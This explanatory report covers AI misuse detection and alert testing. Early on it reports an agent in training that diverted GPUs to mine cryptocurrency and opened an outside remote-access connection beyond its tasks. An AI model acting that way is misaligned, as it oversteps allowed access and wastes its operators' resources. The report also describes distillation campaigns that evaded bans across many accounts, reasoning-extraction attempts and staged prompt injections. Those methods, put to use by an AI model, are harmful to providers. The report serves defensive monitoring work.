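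Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach internal network resources, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated them as an ordinary security incident, perhaps caused by a wrong network setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

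The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code, and the team found in the model's logs that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. It had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In another incident, it opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside Alibaba Cloud. Neither action was mentioned in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

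The matching times and the logged tool calls are good evidence that the agent, not an intruder, was responsible. However, this is the team's own account, and it gives no figures for the number of episodes, the amount of computation lost or the time between the first mining and the first alert. It also doesn't show how often a finished agent would do this when deployed to customers, because agents in training try many unusual actions and the team later added training data meant to discourage unsafe ones.

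The team says the first sign was an ordinary cloud security alert, not its training curves. A chart of processor use would probably not have revealed the mining, because processors are expected to be busy during training. Processors rented by the hour cost the same whether they train a model or mine coins, so the loss appears as slower training rather than a higher bill. The program that runs the agent checks for loops and failed tool calls, but successful mining involves neither.

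To detect the violation earlier, the team would have needed a list of the programs and network addresses the agent was allowed to use, and an alert the first time it used anything else. If the team had also recorded which training episode made each outgoing connection, they could have traced the first firewall alert to the agent immediately, without comparing records from several runs.

Loops that keep calling a paid model are easier to notice than mining, because every turn adds tokens to the bill. They also become expensive quickly if the agent rereads its whole history on each turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 turns and about 500 million over 1,000 turns. Without a discount for cached input, a loop with ten times as many turns costs about a hundred times as much.

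The Claude Code bug that repeatedly deleted old reasoning was a milder case of software increasing usage without anyone stealing compute. Users' reports helped Anthropic find the bug, whereas the ROME team received a security alert before anyone outside could have noticed the problem.

### Mass querying through many accounts

Model providers also look for customers who try to copy a model by sending it huge numbers of requests. These customers may use **distillation**, which means training one model on another's outputs and is common and legitimate when the provider permits it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

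That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy but honest customer could easily exceed. The accounts were suspicious because of what they had in common. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The prompts in such campaigns can look harmless individually, but variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. If 500 accounts sent 50,000 similar prompts, each would send only 100 on average, so the provider would have to count similar prompts across the whole service to detect the pattern.

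Anthropic's September 2026 report extended the accusations to seven Chinese companies. The averages in the table below are calculated from its figures.

| Company | Period | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
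| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An alert at 500 exchanges a day would catch a typical Alibaba account, which sent one about every 100 seconds around the clock. It would miss nearly all of the accounts used by the other two companies, catching only any that were much busier than average.

Moonshot's traffic was especially hard to recognise from its content because real customers had written the requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently sent Claude requests meant for its own Kimi model, returned Claude's answers and saved some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot's customers might have discovered this with tests that identify a model from its answers.

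A provider that counts banned accounts can also misjudge whether its response worked. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group and continued querying. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It can also ask users to prove their identity, which does less harm than an immediate ban if the suspicion is wrong. The milder response matters because the resellers that run such accounts may mix distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

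A provider's income is a poor warning signal of stolen compute. Some of these accounts used stolen payment cards, so the extra traffic could look like growing sales until the cardholders disputed the charges. Others used stolen API keys, so it was left to the keys' owners to discover the cost.

The providers give few figures for how quickly they detected misuse. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign may already have collected millions of exchanges by then. When Anthropic released a new Claude model while still monitoring the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a large, coordinated move by related accounts is a useful signal of misuse, although many honest customers also try new models immediately.

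Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says its systems recognised the attack "in real time" and protected the reasoning. Google doesn't say how many prompts arrived before the first alert, so its detection speed is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

Anthropic found that a company had tested more than 12,000 requests to see which would extract Claude's reasoning. Claude's protections blocked most of them, and the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Grouping the blocked requests by related accounts could have revealed a sudden rise and prompted an investigation before the larger campaign began. A provider that counts blocked requests only as successes would miss this warning.

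The campaigns as a whole date back to at least late 2024, according to a September 2026 joint advisory from three US security agencies, reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The advisory also covers GPT, Gemini and Grok models. MeriTalk reports that the companies spread their activity over several providers and cloud platforms, which made it harder to detect. Each provider sees only its own share of such traffic, so detecting the campaigns earlier might have required providers to exchange warning signs, as Anthropic says it now does.

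These accounts come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse, and outsiders can't check most of the logs. Anthropic says it matched request data to individual researchers in some cases and that other companies had observed the same actors. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

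The totals can also change substantially. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, reports an earlier figure of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, while the September report gives more than 151 million for May to July 2026. Later traffic may explain much of the increase, so the gap doesn't measure how much Anthropic missed at first.

### When ordinary alerts are enough

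The last column of the table contains suggestions based on the published accounts. Nobody has tested whether these alerts would have fired earlier.

| Case | What revealed it | Kind of signal | What an earlier alert would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Prohibited content made with customers' keys | AI-specific | Normal networks and types of use for each key |
| Cloud credentials, 2024 | Observation by Sysdig's researchers | Outside security research | An alert on first use of a model service |
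| Key used for three weeks, 2026 | Anthropic's investigation of criminal misuse | Probably AI-specific | A separate key and baseline for each vendor |
| ROME | Firewall alerts | Ordinary cloud security | Permitted programs and addresses, linked to training episodes |
| Gemini campaign | Attempts to extract reasoning | AI-specific | Little, if Google's account of its speed is right |
| Claude distillation | Related accounts, payments, timing and prompts | AI-specific and ordinary account data | Comparisons across accounts and providers |

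Ordinary alerts work best when an operator can define normal use narrowly. A training server needs to contact only a few outside computers, and a shop knows which of its servers should use its key. Anthropic and Google can't set such strict rules for a public service, because honest customers connect from many networks and use the models in very different ways.

None of the cases in the table were discovered through a billing alert, but this is only weak evidence against such alerts, because a customer whose alert fires on the first evening can cancel the key and pay a small bill without telling anyone outside the company.

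## Testing whether alerts fire

An operator can find out whether an alert works without waiting for a real theft or a bad update. In an alert test, a red team gets permission to stage a harmless version of the event, then checks whether monitoring records it and raises an alert, and whether anyone responds.

If attempts at prompt injection or other attacks don't trigger the appropriate alerts, OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) calls this a critical gap in the organisation's defences and a crucial finding for the red team's report. A chatbot could refuse every injected instruction and still fail this test if no alert fired, because nobody would know it had been attacked.

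OWASP says operators should also notice when there are many attacks that each stay below the alert threshold. Suppose the shop's guardrail normally blocks 40 requests a day, with a standard deviation of about 6, and an alert fires when it blocks more than ten from one account. If the red team sends 60 requests that the guardrail blocks, six from each of ten accounts, no account reaches the limit. But the day's total rises to about 100, ten standard deviations above normal, so an alert on the total should fire. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how similar refused requests are, because someone who keeps rewording the same request leaves many near-duplicates.

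OWASP expects red teams to check that the monitoring works, not to build it. Its checklists include tests of alert coverage, incident response, quotas and spending controls. For agents, they also include simulating a breach of a threshold to see whether the person responsible for checking the agent finds out. OWASP recommends assessing applications weekly or more often because a model's output varies and changes. That is realistic for automated checks, but few teams could stage a full incident for their staff every week.

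The GenAI Red Teaming Manual, a newer document on OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page, is a draft open for public comment, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it. NeuralTrust says that for each confirmed exploit, the red team also produces something that helps detect it, which the defenders add to their monitoring rules. This step, as described, starts from attacks that worked, so an operator would have to add a rule separately for a blocked attack that raised no alert.

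### Testing more than the model

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI red teams focus too much on flaws in the model and should also examine the whole system, from the first decision to use AI until its retirement. During the maintenance stage, this includes examining the monitoring and alerting. They say many organisations track basic technical metrics but not gradual changes in behaviour. They also say that incident procedures written for ordinary software may not suit AI failures, which can take specialist knowledge to diagnose.

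They offer an argument rather than an experiment, and acknowledge that practices from computer security may not transfer fully to AI. But their main point is hard to dispute for alerts. Testing the shop's model can show whether it writes abuse when provoked, but not whether the abuse alert goes to the inbox of someone who has left the company.

Testing the model separately is still useful because it is cheaper, researchers can repeat it thousands of times, and it makes the cause of a failure easier to find. When a test of the whole system fails, researchers may have to check the model, the classifier, the alert rule and the staff rota.

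### Staging an event safely

An alert test has eight steps:

1. Authorise the test and set its scope. The system's owner approves the systems, accounts and dates in writing and names someone who can stop the test at any time. An operator who uses another company's model should also ask that company, which might otherwise suspend the account.
2. Choose the events. These should represent the harms that matter most to the operator, plus some harmless look-alikes, such as a customer quoting an insult or a legitimate job that uses many tokens. Without look-alikes, an alert that fires constantly would get a perfect score.
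3. Write down which alert should fire for each event, who should receive it, what that person should do and by when. A team that sets the deadline afterwards can too easily excuse a slow response.
4. Stage the events with test accounts, invented data and tools that only record the request. Give each event an identifier that the test's controllers can recognise but the staff on duty can't.
5. Record the time of each stage, from the start of the event to the log entry, the alert, its delivery and the response.
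6. Clean up by cancelling test keys, removing planted documents and deleting staged data from the baseline.
7. Repair whatever failed.
8. Retest with the same events, then with new ones.

The identifier keeps the team from mistaking an unrelated false alarm for a successful test. If an alert fires at random about once a day, it has a 15% chance of firing within a four-hour deadline. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends that each alert include a unique number, the time, the source, the severity, and the request and response involved. The controllers can use these details to check that the alert was about the staged event.

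Leftover test data can also disable the alert the team was testing. Suppose staged toxic answers raise the shop's flagged answers from 216 to 232 a day for three weeks, and those weeks later become the reference period. A real doubling of toxicity would then produce 232 flags a day, the same as in the reference period, and the alert would not fire.

The table applies the method to three events at the shop. The limits and deadlines are illustrative.

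| Event | Safe way to stage it | Expected alert | Deadline for the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity gradually doubles | Add marked toxic answers to the monitoring data, where no customer can see them | CUSUM on the flagged rate | Three weeks |
| Token use surges | Give a test account long but ordinary writing tasks, with a hard stop at 150,000 tokens | Account exceeds 100,000 output tokens | Ten minutes after crossing the limit |
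| Someone attempts an injection | Put a marked instruction in a test document, asking for a dummy tool | Request for a tool that the customer's task doesn't need | Before the tool would have acted |

To test the alert for a shift in toxicity, the team could start with a few extra toxic answers a day and build up to 20, of which the classifier would flag about 16. Once the rate has doubled, the CUSUM described earlier takes nine or ten days on average to fire, so a ten-day deadline would fail many working alerts. A working CUSUM has a better than 90% chance of firing within three weeks at the doubled rate, so the three-week deadline should start when the rate has doubled.

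A larger shift makes the test shorter. If the toxicity rate rose straight to 0.56%, the CUSUM would fire in less than two days on average, but the test wouldn't show that it can detect a doubling. During either test, the controllers need a second chart that leaves out the marked answers, or they might mistake a real rise for part of the exercise.

The response also needs a safe stopping point. If an engineer believes the alert is real and decides to go back to last month's model, the controllers should step in before the engineer changes the live system. They can then record the decision as the response without disrupting customers.

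A token surge is cheap to stage. At the shop's price, 100,000 output tokens cost $1, and the hard stop limits the cost to $1.50. Writing false usage records into the log would cost nothing, but it wouldn't show whether the meter omits reasoning tokens or whether the records arrive eight hours late.

**The injection attempt.** The dummy tool lets the team check, without risking any data, whether the model followed the planted instruction. For a real tool that sends money or email, an alert a minute after the action may be too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore defines a "harm window", which opens when an agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

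In one example, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a password-stealing email and sends out the stolen data at message 68. An alert at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and one at message 71 would come after the theft. In the data, the typical window for a timely alert was ten messages for harmful tasks spread over several requests, but only two for prompt injections. A person can rarely read and act on an alert within two messages, so an injection alert must trigger an automatic block to prevent the harm.

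Once the planned events are over, the red team can look for kinds of harm that no existing alert covers.

### When the attack fails

An attack can succeed or fail, and an alert may or may not fire in either case, so recording only whether the attack succeeded doesn't show whether the alert fired.

| | An alert fires | No alert fires |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | Prevention failed, but staff can limit the damage | Prevention and monitoring both failed |
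| The attack fails | Staff learn that someone is trying | Prevention worked, but the attacker can keep trying unnoticed |

A successful attack that raises no alert is the most urgent problem to fix. A failed attack that raises no alert is harder to judge. If the shop's staff received a message for every blocked request, they would get 40 on a normal day and soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to log individual blocked requests and raise an alert when their number or similarity becomes unusual. The team should count a missing alert as a failure only if the written plan called for one.

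Published detection rates depend on the same choice. In their prompt-injection data, Pramod and colleagues counted a conversation as benign if the agent ignored the injection and completed the user's task. Flagging such a conversation would therefore count as a false alarm, even though OWASP would want a security team to learn of the attempt. An operator who wants alerts on failed attacks should separately measure how well the monitor detects them.

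### Surprise tests and replayed logs

Staff who expect a test watch their screens more closely, so an announced test can overestimate how well they would respond to a real attack. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2024, suggests how much a warning can matter. In the assessment it describes, a red team broke into a critical infrastructure organisation and officially notified it of the weakness the team had used. The defenders then began searching and found much of the team's activity on Linux computers, but missed most of it on Windows computers. The Windows monitoring was also weaker, so the warning explains only part of the difference.

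CISA runs some assessments without telling the target, which makes them more realistic, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2023 SILENTSHIELD Red Team Activity Report*. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that in one such assessment, the red team stayed on a federal agency's network for five months before telling the security staff. The agency had not collected, kept or analysed its logs effectively. CISA then worked openly with the defenders to improve their detection. This order is sensible because the test can't be a surprise once the defenders know about it.

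A surprise test needs a few insiders who know about it, called trusted agents, because a correct response can do damage. At the infrastructure organisation, fully removing the red team would have meant shutting down a server that hundreds of systems relied on. The red team and the trusted agents eventually told the defenders to report the activity they saw instead of blocking it. An announced test is safer for a first attempt, when nobody knows whether the emergency stop works.

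The team must also choose whether to test alerts on live traffic or replayed logs. In a replay, the team adds staged events to old records and runs the alert rule on them. It can test a three-week shift in toxicity in a few seconds and repeat the test with 1,000 different samples. If the rule fired in 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, which would be impractical to achieve with live tests.

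However, a replay starts from existing records, so it doesn't check whether the application would have recorded the event, whether the alert would have reached a phone or whether anyone would have answered. It also can't show what an agent would have done next if a guardrail had interrupted it. The shop could use replays to set the thresholds, then stage a few live events to test the steps that replays don't cover.

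### Scoring twenty events

Suppose the shop stages 20 live events over several months. The application logs all 20, and 16 of them raise an alert. Fourteen alerts reach the right person, who takes the agreed action before the deadline in 11 cases.

| Stage | Events | Share of the previous stage | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 20 | | 100% |
| Logged | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Alert raised | 16 | 80% | 80% |
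| Alert delivered | 14 | 87.5% | 70% |
| Handled in time | 11 | 78.6% | 55% |

Each stage looks fairly good by itself, but the shop handled only 55% of the events in time. The stage rates also help the shop decide what to fix. If every event raised an alert and the later stages' rates stayed the same, the shop would handle about 69% of events in time. Perfect delivery alone would raise the rate to 63%, and perfect handling alone to 70%. Delivery offers the smallest gain, but it might still be the first thing to fix because correcting an old phone number takes five minutes.

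Twenty events give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the end-to-end rate runs from about 32% to 77%, so the shop can't tell whether it would handle a third of such events or three quarters. Even a perfect result would leave considerable doubt. If the shop had missed none of the 20, the true miss rate could still be about 14%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. This is the miss rate at which a run of 20 successes would have a 5% chance:

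$$(1-m)^{20} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

To bring the bound below 5%, the shop would need 59 events without a miss.

These calculations assume that the events are independent. If the shop had staged five kinds of event four times each, one disabled rule could explain all four events that raised no alert, in which case the interval would be too narrow. The shop would learn more by staging new kinds of event than by repeating the same ones, unless it suspects that a particular alert works only some of the time.

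Small samples are also a problem when retesting. If the shop handled 16 of 20 events after the repairs, the improvement from 55% to 80% could be luck. By the formula given earlier for comparing two periods, reliably distinguishing those rates takes just over 50 events in each round. Repeating the nine failed events can confirm that specific faults, such as a disabled rule or a wrong address, are gone. Estimating the overall rate requires new events, because the staff may have learned to recognise the old ones.

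The scorecard also needs to include the harmless look-alike events. If the team staged 20 of them and five raised alerts, those five count toward the false alarm rate. Otherwise the team could improve its score by lowering every alert threshold.

### Measured detection rates for monitors and guardrails

Most published results cover only one stage of the scorecard, whether a monitor flags harmful text or actions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the AI company Reflection AI's own monitor. The monitor uses the numbers inside the model as it processes each token to detect signs that a user is misusing the model for cyberattacks. It detected 93.1% of harmful excerpts from agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. The researchers set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions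 in the data used for calibration.

The new monitor missed about a quarter as many harmful excerpts. It slowed the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but it needed an additional graphics processor. Its training data came from automated red teaming and outside suppliers, so its detection rate for real customers' misuse could be different.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 conversations. In most of these, a language model had written the agent's actions and the tools' replies. Monitors that judged what the agent was doing had an AUC of 0.95 for harmful tasks spread over several requests and 0.99 for prompt injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injections, about the same as guessing.

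The monitors' timing was much worse than one would expect from these scores. When a harmful task was spread over several requests, all the monitors were poor at raising their first flag within the harm window. An ordinary detection rate counts a flag as a success even if it comes after the data have gone, which an alert test would treat as a missed deadline. An operator comparing monitors should therefore ask what share of alerts came in time.

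Commercial guardrails seem to have improved, though the evidence is indirect. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) found that specialised products sometimes had detection rates close to zero, even on direct harmful questions. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 guardrails and general-purpose models from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. The best specialised systems detected 93% to 96% of harmful content, about the same as the best general-purpose models, and the specialised systems were typically about five times as fast. The two studies used different test data and different sets of products, so the figures don't measure how much any one product improved.

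Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases, which cause many of the mistakes in live use. They also left hate speech out of the test of model outputs, because replies to hateful statements tended to agree without adding new harmful information. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these products would detect a chatbot that had started to abuse customers. The test used 300 harmless prompts, so even a product that flagged none of them could have a false alarm rate of about 1%, or 200 false flags a day at the shop.

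A good classifier can't make up for failures in delivering or handling alerts. If the shop's alerts fired for 95% of events instead of 80%, and delivery and handling stayed the same, the shop would still handle only 65% of events in time.

Few results of complete alert tests on AI applications are public. None of the studies and guidance discussed here reports how often a staged rise in toxicity or token use led to an alert that someone handled in time. One reason may be that red teams focus on model flaws, which Majumdar and colleagues criticise. Companies also have good reason to keep such results private, since a list of alerts that failed would help an attacker.

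### Staged attacks on ordinary computer networks

The closest published results come from CISA's assessments of ordinary networks. After a period of secret activity, CISA's red team deliberately carries out "measurable events", which are actions that should provoke a response. *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* describes 13 such events at a large critical infrastructure organisation in 2022. It lists where the organisation should have detected the activity and how its staff should have reacted, and compares this with the reactions they reported.

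Ten of the 13 events brought no reported reaction. CISA considered the organisation's approach to security mature, and the organisation regularly paid for test attacks on its own systems. The assessment published in 2024, of an organisation that CISA doesn't name, also had 13 events. The table compares some of the results.

| Staged event | Reaction in 2022 | Reaction in the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
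| Sending 1 GB of mock sensitive data outside | None | A proxy probably blocked the first attempt; staff cut off access hours after another succeeded |
| Creating a powerful administrator account | None | None at first, because someone had disabled the alert; it fired on a retest |
| Locking several administrators out | None | An automatic lock, which ended within minutes; no identified response by staff |
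| Connecting a central server directly to an outside computer | None | None |
| Uploading a well-known malicious file | Antivirus software removed it | Security software removed it |
| Simulating ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it; staff then found every affected computer |

The organisation already had a suitable rule for new administrator accounts, so a review of its documents might have concluded that the organisation would detect them. By staging the event, the red team and the trusted agents discovered that the rule was disabled. The organisation enabled the alert, and the red team repeated the event. This time a trusted agent supplied a screenshot of the alert, which proves that it reached a dashboard, but not that the staff on duty would have noticed it.

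Automatic removal of the malicious file is harder to score. It stopped the immediate harm, but CISA says that finding such a file on a central server should trigger an urgent investigation, since someone must have gained access to put it there. The same problem arises when an AI guardrail blocks an abusive answer and nobody investigates why the model wrote it.

Baselines did help in one case. The organisation in the 2024 report noticed that a login key was active at unusual times and for unusually long periods, and so discovered that the red team was using a stolen key. The shop could set alerts for the same kind of unusual activity on its API keys.

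These results don't provide a detection rate for AI monitoring, because both organisations asked for an assessment and the events tested network security, not toxicity or token use. Even for the 2022 organisation, three reactions in 13 events give a 95% interval from about 5% to 54%, and some events were closely related. In the later assessment, the red team may have missed some responses because it couldn't see them all and had no neutral observers to help judge them. An operator can avoid this by giving the controllers access to the alert log and the staff's incident records before the test begins.

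### Alerts that nobody reads

The red team in the 2024 report also triggered alerts that the defenders never reviewed. One came from security software that had stopped the team's first malicious email attachment or download. If someone had read it, the organisation could have learned of the attack before the team found another way in.

CISA doesn't report how many alerts the staff received or what share they read, so it isn't clear whether they were overloaded. Majumdar and colleagues warn that false positives lead to alert fatigue and can hide real incidents, but they give no figures. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues counts the sources that report the problem, but that count doesn't measure how many alerts people ignore.

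As calculated earlier, the shop's monitor would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations a day at a 5% false alarm rate, while catching fewer than 20 harmful ones. Reading the flagged conversations at two minutes each would take about 34 hours a day, the work of more than four full-time employees. At the 10% false alarm limit that Pramod and colleagues use, the work would roughly double.

The shop can reduce the load by sending individual flags to a queue, reading a sample of them, and contacting the engineer on duty only when the total is unusual. This wouldn't suit an agent that can transfer money, because one correct flag may justify an immediate block.

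An alert test can measure whether staff workload affects the response. The team would stage similar events in quiet and busy periods and compare the shares that staff handled in time. It would need about 59 delivered alerts in each period to reliably distinguish a 90% share from a 70% share. A small team couldn't stage that many, but it could record how long staff take to open each real alert and whether they act on it. If staff close most alerts within a few seconds, the team should look for false alarms to remove before adding another rule.
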